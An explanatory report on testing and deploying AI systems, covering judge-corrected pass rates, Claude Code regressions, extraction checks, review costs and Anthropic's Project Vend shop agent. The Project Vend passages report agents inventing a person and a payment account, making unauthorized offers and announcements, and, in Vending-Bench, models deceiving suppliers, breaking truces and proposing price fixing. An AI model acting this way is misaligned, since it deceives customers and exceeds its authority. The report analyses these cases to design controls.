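Here p is the share of outputs the judge passes, a is the share of good outputs it accepts, and r is the share of bad outputs it rejects. The example gives (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93%. As a check, 1,000 outputs would include about 933 good ones and 67 bad ones. The judge would pass about 887 of the good ones and 13 of the bad ones, for a total of 900, which matches the 90% pass rate.

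The raw figure is too low here because good outputs are so common that the judge rejects more good outputs than it accepts bad ones. With this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true pass rate is 80%. Below that, the raw figure is too high. If half of the outputs were good, the judge would pass 57.5%.

The 93% is only as reliable as the estimates of a and r. Suppose they come from a test in which the judge accepted 38 of 40 good outputs and rejected 32 of 40 bad ones. With 1,000 judged outputs, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 100%. Having the judge grade more outputs would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the judge accepts good ones. If the expert labeled 200 good outputs instead of 40, and the judge again accepted 95%, the interval would narrow to between 89% and 98%.

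A new model can also make the correction wrong. Suppose the old model's true pass rate is 90% and the new model's is 88%. The new model's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge rejects only half of them. The judge then passes 87.5% of the old model's outputs and 89.6% of the new model's. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on the old model gives 90% and about 93%, so the worse model appears better.

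*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. The study measures a judge by a + r − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 as a judge of one model's answers and only 0.09 as a judge of another's. Using the same correction for both models can then lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. Both models were small, and the judges did better on mathematics, so the size of the problem will vary. Still, a team that changes models should have an expert label some of the new model's outputs before relying on the old correction.

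### What a perfect score proves

If a product passes all of 300 independent test cases, its failure rate could still be about 1%. A product that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300. A higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so 1% is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases:

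| Cases, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Even a failure rate of 0.1% can affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. If each had one weekly conversation, failures at that rate would affect half a million people a week.

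The cases have to be independent and resemble what users actually send. Running 100 cases three times each doesn't count as 300 cases, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Nor do 300 versions of the same ten requests count as 300 independent cases. Repeated runs are useful for estimating pass^k, but the team learns little from them about requests it left out. The limit also applies only to what the cases test, so 300 correct answers in mathematics would have put no limit on GPT-4o's sycophancy.

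Common formulas for error bars can hide this uncertainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the standard formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives an error of zero when every case passes. A score of 20 out of 20 would therefore imply a true rate of exactly 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others, which runs from 84% to 100% for the same score. The problem also affects imperfect scores. In their simulations with 100 cases, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

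### Three changes to Claude Code

A team should rerun its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or anything else in the scaffold. In spring 2026 Anthropic had trouble with Claude Code, its programming agent, although the models underneath had not become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around them:

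| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Earlier reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Nothing wrong |
| New prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in several weeks |

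The tests worked for the change in reasoning effort. Anthropic knew that quality would fall a little and thought users would prefer the speed, but many didn't. The deletion was a programming error. The software should have cleared the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost its record of why it had made earlier decisions. Code reviews and automated tests missed the error because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

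The prompt line most resembles the GPT-4o update. It was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in final replies unless the task needed more. The first set of tests showed no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set, and one test showed a 3% drop. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was wrong, but Anthropic initially did not reproduce the problems users reported, either in its tests or in its staff's own use of Claude Code. Many employees were using a different version from the public.

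The changes affected both Claude Code and the Agent SDK, a kit that other developers use to build agents. They did not affect products that called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

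A small decline is hard to detect even with the right test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 87%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 1,800 cases for each version if the two versions get different cases. If both get the same cases, and 5% change from pass to fail while 2% change from fail to pass, about 600 cases are enough. Reading the cases that changed can reveal a cause sooner, for example if every new failure is an explanation that was cut short.

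### Fixed versions, gradual release and rollback

A model can also change without the product team doing anything. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) distinguishes an alias, a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version, from a pinned ID, which refers to one particular version. With a pinned ID, the team decides when to switch and can first run its evaluation set on both versions, which is worth doing because a newer model sometimes scores lower.

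A product can change even when its model is pinned. Two of the three changes to Claude Code were to the prompt and the reasoning setting, so a team should record these, along with the tools and the judge, as parts of one version. Changing one part at a time also makes the cause of a problem easier to find. The finished combination still needs its own test, because several changes at OpenAI that had each looked good may have caused the sycophancy together.

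No evaluation set covers everything, so a careful team releases a new version to a small share of users and waits before extending it to more. Anthropic has promised such waiting periods for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. The wait allows time for slower problems to appear, such as a bug that affects only sessions left idle for an hour. OpenAI tried its update on a small group, but the trial mostly measured approval. A company that sells a refund agent would learn more by counting the customers who had to contact it again about the same refund. OpenAI also plans to let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them directly, which could bring up complaints that no metric covers. Checks on live outputs can stop some of the remaining errors before they reach users.

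If the new version is worse, the team needs a quick way to roll it back. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced the flattery within hours, while the full rollback took about a day. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so a team should run any new test on the old version too before treating it as a safe fallback. Restoring an agent's old version doesn't undo what the new one did. If the company records which version handled each request, it can at least find the orders that the faulty one canceled.

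## Checking layers in a document-extraction pipeline

Even a well-tested model makes some mistakes after release, so many teams put checks between the model and whatever uses its output. They often do this in document extraction, where a model reads free text, such as a doctor's notes, and fills in the fixed fields of a record, such as the drug, the reaction and the date. Another program may then use the record without anyone reading it first.

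InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, describes a benchmark of six such checks, or reliability layers, stacked on an extraction model. The records were probably of adverse drug events (harm caused by medicines), since InfoQ's *Engineering on Shifting Ground* lists such a project in a series on dependable AI systems. Voting among repeated answers and asking the model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover any accuracy. Reliability improved more when a deterministic lookup, which always returns the same result for the same input, replaced some of the model's work. Deterministic checks also did better than paid models. The first extraction limited how many correct records the pipeline could produce, so InfoQ advises improving it before adding more checks.

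InfoQ is a trade publication for software developers, and one benchmark can't show how the layers would rank with other documents or models. A layer's measured effect also depends on its place in the stack, because it can only act on errors that earlier layers left. The central finding is easier to trust than any ranking because part of it is arithmetic. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that a check that withholds answers without replacing them cannot raise the number of correct ones.

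### Accuracy and yield

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records, 900 of them correctly. A check flags 80% of the wrong records and 10% of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and sent to a person | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Passed automatically | 810 | 20 | 830 |

Of the 830 records that pass the check, 810 (97.6%) are correct, compared with 90% of all records before the check. But yield, the share of all cases that the system completes correctly without human help, has fallen from 90% to 81%. If people get all 170 flagged records right, 980 of the 1,000 final records will be correct, though more than half of the flagged records needed no change.

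*DAY24替 Reliability Gate 加上 Answer Contract* (F24131128, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a small test by a pseudonymous blogger. A model answered 48 questions seven times each, and a program accepted an answer only if the samples agreed closely enough. The program rejected 15 of the 17 wrong answers but accepted only 30 of the 48 answers overall. By these figures, accuracy rose from 65% to 93%, while yield fell from 65% to 58%. The blogger had set a minimum acceptance rate of 80% beforehand, so the test counted as a failure.

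The samples all agreed on both wrong answers that got through. The model had written "456 seconds" and "441 seconds" where the answer key had only the number. More sampling would not have caught these errors, but a line of code that removes the unit would have fixed both.

Published scores can also hide how often a model fails to answer. Fronset's *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026), a vendor's benchmark report, scores Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 9.6 out of 10 for structured extraction, but the model answered on only 76% of attempts. MiniMax M3 scored 9.36 and answered on 58%.

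Checks on finished records also can't flag a record that the model never extracted. On a task of refining factual claims, Fronset's *Fails Less, Fails Silently* (2026) reports failure rates of 25.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 38.0% for MiniMax M3. Gemini's failures were mostly dropped material, which is hard to notice because a list with one claim missing looks complete. Suppose the documents in the example contained 1,100 records, and the model extracted 1,000 of them, 900 correctly. The 830 records that pass the checks are still 97.6% accurate, but the yield is 810/1,100, or 74%. Later checks on the extracted records can't raise the yield above 900/1,100, or 82%, unless they also correct some records.

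### Valid form and false content

The first layer usually controls the form of the output. The model must return its record in JSON, a text format with named fields, and a schema specifies which fields are required and what each may contain. Backend Engineering Essentials' *LLM Output Parsing and Structured Extraction Reliability* describes three ways to enforce a schema. A team can use constraints built into the provider's interface, have a program check the output and ask the model to try again if the check fails, or use constrained decoding if it runs the model itself.

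Constrained decoding adjusts the model's token probabilities. Suppose the next field is a patient's smoking status and the schema allows "past", "current" and "none". The software sets to zero the probability of every token that can't begin one of those words, scales up the rest, and picks a token as usual. It repeats this for each token, so the field always contains a permitted value.

If the doctor's note doesn't mention smoking, the schema still forces the model to pick one of the three permitted values. The result is an invented fact that every later program will accept. Adding "not stated" to the permitted values lets the model leave the question open. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), a study of extracting patients' social circumstances, handled the same gap after extraction by deleting any event whose status came back as "unknown".

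*How to Get Reliable Structured Data Out of an LLM* (Pawar, 2026) lists failures familiar from building a résumé tool: an invented date, eight items in a list that allows five, and a valid JSON object with one field missing. A schema check catches the extra items, and the missing field if the schema requires it, but it can't catch the invented date, because the date has the right format.

Output that parses without errors can still have the wrong structure. A Microsoft team built a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for dashboards, compliance staff and the next crew. According to Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026), every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the list of sections those users needed. The team decided that the model was doing work that ordinary software should do, so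 it divided the fields between the two and split the process into four passes. Microsoft reports that this raised schema compliance from 0% to 100%. Schema compliance measures only structure, so a summary with every required section can still be wrong about what happened on the shift.

### Lookups and rules

A lookup helps wherever the right answer is already in a table. Drug-safety databases, for example, record reactions with codes from MedDRA, a standard dictionary, so that different descriptions of the same reaction can be counted together. A model asked for a code may write a plausible but wrong number, because the codes are arbitrary and it can't work them out. With a lookup, the model only has to copy the words that describe the reaction, and a program finds them in the dictionary. If there is no entry, the program returns nothing and the record can go to a person.

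A lookup removes one source of error, but the model can still copy the wrong words from the document, and the lookup then returns a valid code for a reaction the patient didn't have. Patients and doctors also use expressions that no dictionary lists.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a weaker version of the same idea. Software finds relevant entries in a knowledge base and adds them to the prompt, but the model still writes the answer and may misread or ignore the entries. Ma (2026), in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, found this effective for identifying adverse drug events in Chinese clinical notes with a curated knowledge base on the subject. This peer-reviewed result supports InfoQ's preference for stored facts, though the study didn't test lookups alone.

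Rules can check values that can't be looked up. A program can reject an end date that comes before the start date, or a dose a hundred times the usual one. It can also compare a record with its source. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from documents and has to give the source text for each. If that text doesn't exactly match the document, a program slides a window along the document, measures how similar the characters are, and discards the rule unless the best score is above 0.85. A second check, one of the few that can find missing material, looks for passages that state a requirement no surviving rule covers and sends them back for another extraction.

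A genuine quotation may not support the value next to it, and a comparison that tolerates small differences may accept a sentence that has lost the word "not". But rules take little compute, and some can repair errors. The study of social circumstances used a rule to correct the character positions its model gave for pieces of text. A program can calculate the position of a known phrase from the document, just as it can remove the unit from "456 seconds". In both cases, it gets the right value without relying on the model to produce it, unlike voting and self-correction.

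### Voting and self-correction

In voting, software runs the same request several times and keeps the most common answer. Suppose a model has a chance p of extracting a record correctly on each run, the runs are independent, and every wrong run gives the same wrong answer. The chance that at least two of three runs are right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority answer from three independent runs raises accuracy to 89.6% when each run is correct 80% of the time, but lowers it to 21.6% when each run is correct only 30% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake on every run, voting triples the cost without correcting the mistake.

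*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that voting usually adds 10 to 20 percentage points over step-by-step reasoning alone, citing tests on arithmetic, common sense and symbolic problems with models that included GPT-3. Several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer to such a problem, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Extraction offers fewer ways to reach the right answer, and a model that misreads "stopped because of a rash" as the reason for starting a drug will quite likely misread it again.

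The study of social circumstances reports that a majority vote among three runs improved its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted events that are real with the share of real events that the model found. Withholding events can raise F1 even if the system recovers none that it had missed. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 real events and adds 20 false ones, for an F1 of 0.80. If voting removes ten false events and two real ones, F1 rises to 0.83, even though the system now finds fewer real events. Voting can also restore an event that one run missed, so some of the improvement may come from recovered events, but F1 alone doesn't show how much.

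Disagreement between runs is more useful as a reason to abstain. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares a model's direct answer with the one it reaches after splitting the question into parts. Splitting the question did not supply facts the model lacked, but disagreement between the two answers helped show when the model should abstain. The study also tested ordinary voting, requiring at least four of seven answers to make the same claim. This took eight model calls and about 6.5 times as many tokens as the baseline.

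Self-correction asks the model to review its own answer and rewrite it if necessary. Sethi splits the effect of any such replacement into two parts:

change in correct answers = wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong

In the example, the model could be asked to correct the 170 flagged records. If it repaired 10% of the 80 wrong ones and spoiled 10% of the 90 right ones, it would gain eight correct records and lose nine. If it repaired 30% of the wrong ones instead, it would gain 24 and still lose nine. A check can therefore find errors very well while the corrections that follow do harm. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) is unusual in measuring this harm and recorded 17 instances.

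Sethi tested a check that asked a small Qwen model the same question in three other wordings and replaced the first answer if fewer than half of the new answers agreed with it. In one set of tests, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with a discrimination of 0.990 out of 1. Yet every task had the same outcome as with a single attempt, and the check used 4.32 times as many model calls.

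Sethi shows how easily a test of correction can be too small to find anything. In a larger study with a DeepSeek model, the checks did not replace any of 60 answers to arithmetic problems. A standard two-sided test needs at least six improvements and no losses to reach significance, since six changes in the same direction would occur by chance with probability 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%, and five with probability 6.3%. On a separate diagnostic set, the check could have reached only four errors, so even a perfect correction method could not have produced a significant result. In InfoQ's test, or any team's own trial, a finding that a layer repaired nothing is therefore weak evidence against correction unless the first extraction left enough errors to repair.

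A second model that checks the first at least doesn't start from the same answer. It works best with a narrow question, such as whether a quoted sentence supports a particular value. Different models often share mistakes, however, and the cardiology study warns that if a team treats a single checking model as the truth, its errors go unnoticed and affect every later measurement. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiology questions, used a group of models to check its answer options and left close calls to people. With nine votes, it rejected options with fewer than five in favor, sent those with exactly five to a person, and accepted those with six or more.

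### When to send a record to a person

Whether a person should look at a record depends on what the review costs and what an error costs. If p is the chance that the record is wrong, accepting it costs p × (cost of an error) on average. Reviewing it costs the same whether it is right or wrong. A system should therefore accept a record only if:

p < cost of review / cost of an error

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the system should be at least 98% confident in a result before skipping review, because a 2% chance of error has an expected cost of $2. If an error costs only $10, 80% confidence is enough.

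Applied to the 1,000 records, the rule gives a surprising answer. Of the 830 records that passed, 20 are wrong, which is 2.4%. Unless something else separates the safer ones from the rest, a person should review those as well:

| Policy | Reviews at $2 | Errors at $100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Review the 170 flagged records | $340 | $2,000 | $2,340 |
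| Review everything | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

With the check, the total cost is less than a quarter of the cost of accepting everything, but still slightly more than the cost of having no automation. A check that flagged 90% of the wrong records, with the same rate of false alarms, would leave ten errors and bring the total down to $1,360.

Error rates below the 2% limit seem achievable in extraction. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper on answering database queries from unstructured documents, reports a system that reduced extraction errors from as much as 30% to below 1%. The system lets users trade accuracy against cost, so a team would also have to account for the cost of the lower error rate.

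The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Under Sethi's more general condition, a review is worthwhile only if its expected repairs minus its expected damage exceed its cost. Suppose reviewers fix 80% of the wrong records and spoil 1% of the right ones. The limit then rises from 2% to about 3.7%, because each $2 review achieves less. At that limit, the 830 records should pass without review.

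All of this requires calibrated confidence scores. Suppose the system reports 99% confidence for each of a hundred records, but only 95 are right. Accepting them all costs $500 in errors, while reviewing them would have cost $200. If a score only ranks records from safest to riskiest, a team can't tell which ones exceed the 2% risk of error above which review is cheaper.

Asking the model how sure it is may not help. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an amateur investigation with 640 questions and four models, found that self-reported confidence did not track accuracy, but the stability of repeated answers correlated with it almost perfectly. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, a correlation that high presumably describes averages over groups of questions, so stability is a weaker guide to whether any particular record is correct. Choosing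 a model for its stability may also carry a risk. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with similar scores on medical exam questions, those that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes in a separate test, though much of the effect depended on one of the consistency tests.

Confidence can also change for trivial reasons. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025), one method made the small model Mistral-7B abstain on 31.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions. Adding an extra space to the prompt reduced this to 7.7% in one variant but left it nearly unchanged, at 31.8%, in another. Newer models may be steadier, but a team should set its confidence cutoff using labeled records from its own documents, and test it again after any change to the prompt. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate above the cutoff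 is no more than 2%, the team would need about 150 independent records above the cutoff with no errors.

The number of reviewers also limits how many records people can check. *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, by Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, describes a system that looks for suicidal behavior in a Spanish database of more than 2 billion health records. A fast model classifies each text and passes uncertain ones to a larger model or a person. It passed on only 9%, a good rate for most companies, but 9% of 2 billion is 180 million records. At one minute each, people would need roughly 1,700 working years to read them. Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues consider that impossible and propose more automated checks for the uncertain cases. A team in that position can still have its reviewers start with the records for which the chance of an error multiplied by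 the harm it would cause is highest.

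## An AI that ran an office shop

An agent that runs a business spends money and makes promises to customers, which are usually harder to undo than a wrong record in a database. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop lost money in its first month, according to Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*. Newer models and a redesigned shop later ended most of the losses, but customers could still talk the agent into bad deals.

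### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge. It also had tools for keeping notes on things like the shop's balance, because a month of messages was more text than the model could process at once.

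Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When another suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it announced a service for that. Employees also tried to make it misbehave, but it refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances.

The agent, Claudius, could track down a foreign supplier, but it kept failing at something most people would find easier, which was charging more for an item than it cost. After one employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It bought a large batch and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online,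 Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic staff, who were 99% of the customers, were offered a 25% discount, which meant a loss on anything marked up by less than a third. When one employee questioned the discount, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

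On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking company. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after writing a note about an invented meeting in which the security staff told it the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior.

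Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but blamed many of the failures on missing tools and weak instructions. The company also suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. GPT-4o's problem with flattery makes this explanation plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Newer models, better records and a manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the changes that followed. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7, without any special training in shopkeeping. The agent got a database of customers, suppliers and orders, and its stock list now always showed what the shop had paid for each item. It could use a web browser to compare prices and delivery times, set itself reminders, and create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still couldn't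 pay for purchases itself, so it had to go through a person.

Anthropic also instructed the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a customer's request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most, and compares it to the checklists companies use to keep employees from repeating mistakes.

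A second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's manager. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. The shop then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up all of the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. It refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

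Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its manager. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, much as one would expect from the studies of shared errors between models. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, did better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks.

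Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the second phase. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London, but it still could not reliably profit on even its most popular products.

Customers also found new ways to exploit it. An engineer proposed a contract for 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour suggested $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's price range, and said the next step was to get exact quotes. If onions had cost $1 in January, the shop would have owed the engineer $140. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security guard job at $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. During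 a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

Because its employees may not be typical customers, Anthropic also lent the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tried the designs from both phases. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that the reporters' machine went bankrupt after they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. The item is mainly about a full-sized San Francisco store that Andon Labs later opened with an AI in charge. Its September 2026 headline reports no customers, nothing useful for sale and rapid losses. A new store can fail for many reasons, but the improvement in the office shop evidently did not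 carry over to every other kind of shop.

### Better models or better scaffolding

Between the two phases, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents, and it kept adjusting them throughout. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made some tungsten cubes profitable, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Because these changes overlapped, the sales figures can't show how much each one contributed. Anthropic credits the procedures and the research tools based on what its staff saw in the agent's work, which is useful evidence but weaker than a controlled comparison.

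To separate the model from the scaffold, a team would have to test all four combinations of old and new. With invented figures for weekly profit, the result might look like this:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$100 | $20 |
| New model | −$40 | $200 |

The total improvement is $300. The new model adds $60 with the old scaffold but $180 with the new one, perhaps because only a better model makes good use of a customer database. The model's share of the $300 therefore depends on which scaffold is used for the comparison. Project Vend observed roughly the top-left and bottom-right cells, which are compatible with many different values in the other two. An office shop can't serve the same customers with all four versions, but a team can test each version on recorded requests or simulated customers.

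Andon Labs runs a similar test in simulation, where every model starts with $500 and manages the same vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported a score of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' public leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2*, with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

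These gains are good evidence that models have become better at running this business, but Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Andon Labs calculated that figure for a good strategy, and an ordinary shopkeeper might earn much less. The models' results also have wide margins of error. Opus 5's is about $2,100 either way, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is too small to show that it is better.

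A higher balance can also come from worse behavior. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used deception to make money, while Opus 4.8 apparently did not and earned less. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a version of the test where several agents compete, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. It noted that fixing prices could violate US antitrust law but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six of these simulations.

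Claudius had given away too much, while Opus 5 gave back almost nothing. The two worked in different settings, and Opus 5 had a score to maximize, so the difference may come as much from the goal as from the model. Still, if a team had added stern instructions about profit to stop one model from giving away too much, keeping them after switching models might make the new one give back even less.

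### What the agent may do alone

Anthropic put its pricing procedure in the agent's instructions, but a model can ignore instructions, and a customer can talk it out of following them. Anthropic enforced the rule about purchases by giving the agent, Claudius, no means of payment, so no customer could persuade it to pay a supplier directly. When a mistake would be expensive, removing the agent's ability to make it is much safer than relying on instructions.

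The table applies this idea to the shop. Anthropic used some of these measures in the second phase, such as showing the agent its costs, collecting payment first and leaving purchases to a person. The other measures are based on what went wrong.

| Action | Control in the software | Mistake it would have prevented or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a price | Look up the cost and reject any price below it | Metal cubes sold at a loss |
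| Tell a customer how to pay | Insert the account from a fixed record | The invented Venmo account |
| Give a discount, refund or credit | Apply one weekly limit to all three together | Refunds that replaced discounts |
| Order unusual stock | Require payment first and a person's approval | The large batch of cubes |
| Sign a contract, hire someone or change who is in charge | Let the agent only pass the request to a person | The onion contract, the security job and the election |

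If an agent must research an item before quoting a price, it needs an exact test for when the research is done. An instruction such as "Research the price carefully" leaves the agent to decide when it has done enough. A program can instead block the quote until the order record contains a supplier, a cost and a delivery date, each from a page the agent opened. The program can then calculate the lowest permitted price. Seymour told Claudius to keep margins at 50% or more. Since the margin is a share of the selling price, an item that costs $15 must sell for at least $30. A person can approve exceptions to this minimum, because a shop may sensibly sell milk at a loss the day before it expires.

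The records should come from the systems that handle the sales. An agent's notes to itself are useful, but they can preserve its mistakes, as the note about the meeting with security did. A model may also copy or calculate figures incorrectly. In one message to Claudius, Seymour gave the quarterly target as $15,000, revenue so far as $2,649.20, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80. The error of about $64 did no harm, but a reordering decision might depend on such a figure, and a spreadsheet formula would have calculated it correctly.

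Spending limits work best when they cover everything the agent can give away. Suppose an item costs $12 and sells for $20. A 25% discount still leaves a profit of $3, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $12. A manager who counts only discounts will see an improvement when the agent switches to refunds. A limit also reduces the money lost to odd decisions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a later experiment in which Claude agents traded goods for employees, one agent was allowed to buy itself a present for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, a strange choice that put little money at risk.

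Human approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse. The shop can correct a wrong shelf price within minutes, but it can't easily withdraw a signed contract or a payment to a supplier. If a person has to approve every bag of chips, they will soon approve requests automatically, and a human manager who agrees to eight requests in nine protects the shop no better than Seymour did. The person also needs to see the evidence behind a request. It is easy to approve "Order 20 tungsten cubes?" when the request leaves out the unit cost, the quoted price and the number of customers who have paid. Including them would have exposed the problem without making the request slower to read.

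None of these controls would have made Claudius accept $100 for the Irn-Bru. They only block bad actions, so an agent can obey all of them and still run a poor business. A program could at most list unanswered customer offers that exceed the cost of the goods and keep reminding the agent or its human supervisor about them.

### Whether the weak spots will fade

A team has to decide how much of this scaffolding to build when the next model may not need it. In Tomas Pueyo's drawing, described in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, AI starts as a small irregular blob inside a circle of human ability and grows to cover the circle and far more. By then AI would be better than any shopkeeper, though it might still be worse at shopkeeping than at mathematics.

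The newsletter Philosophical Multicore argues that this is to be expected because AI is already good at helping people develop better AI. Unless progress hits a natural limit or people stop it, systems that do everything better than humans should follow before long. METR's rapidly growing time horizons and the rising scores in the vending simulation fit this view. If it is right, each new model will make some of a team's workarounds unnecessary, so the team should build controls that are easy to remove and rerun its tests without them whenever a new model comes out. A price check that takes two days to build is worth having even if it becomes redundant in six months, but a year spent designing around one model's poor memory may be wasted. Some controls would remain in any case, since companies limit what even their best human employees can sign.

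The data scientist Colin Fraser answered Pueyo with a different drawing, in which AI is a star whose points grow longer while the gaps between them stay deep. If he is right, progress on tasks that models already do well gives little reason to expect progress on the rest. The Algorithmic Bridge sides with Fraser, but both drawings illustrate expectations rather than measurements.

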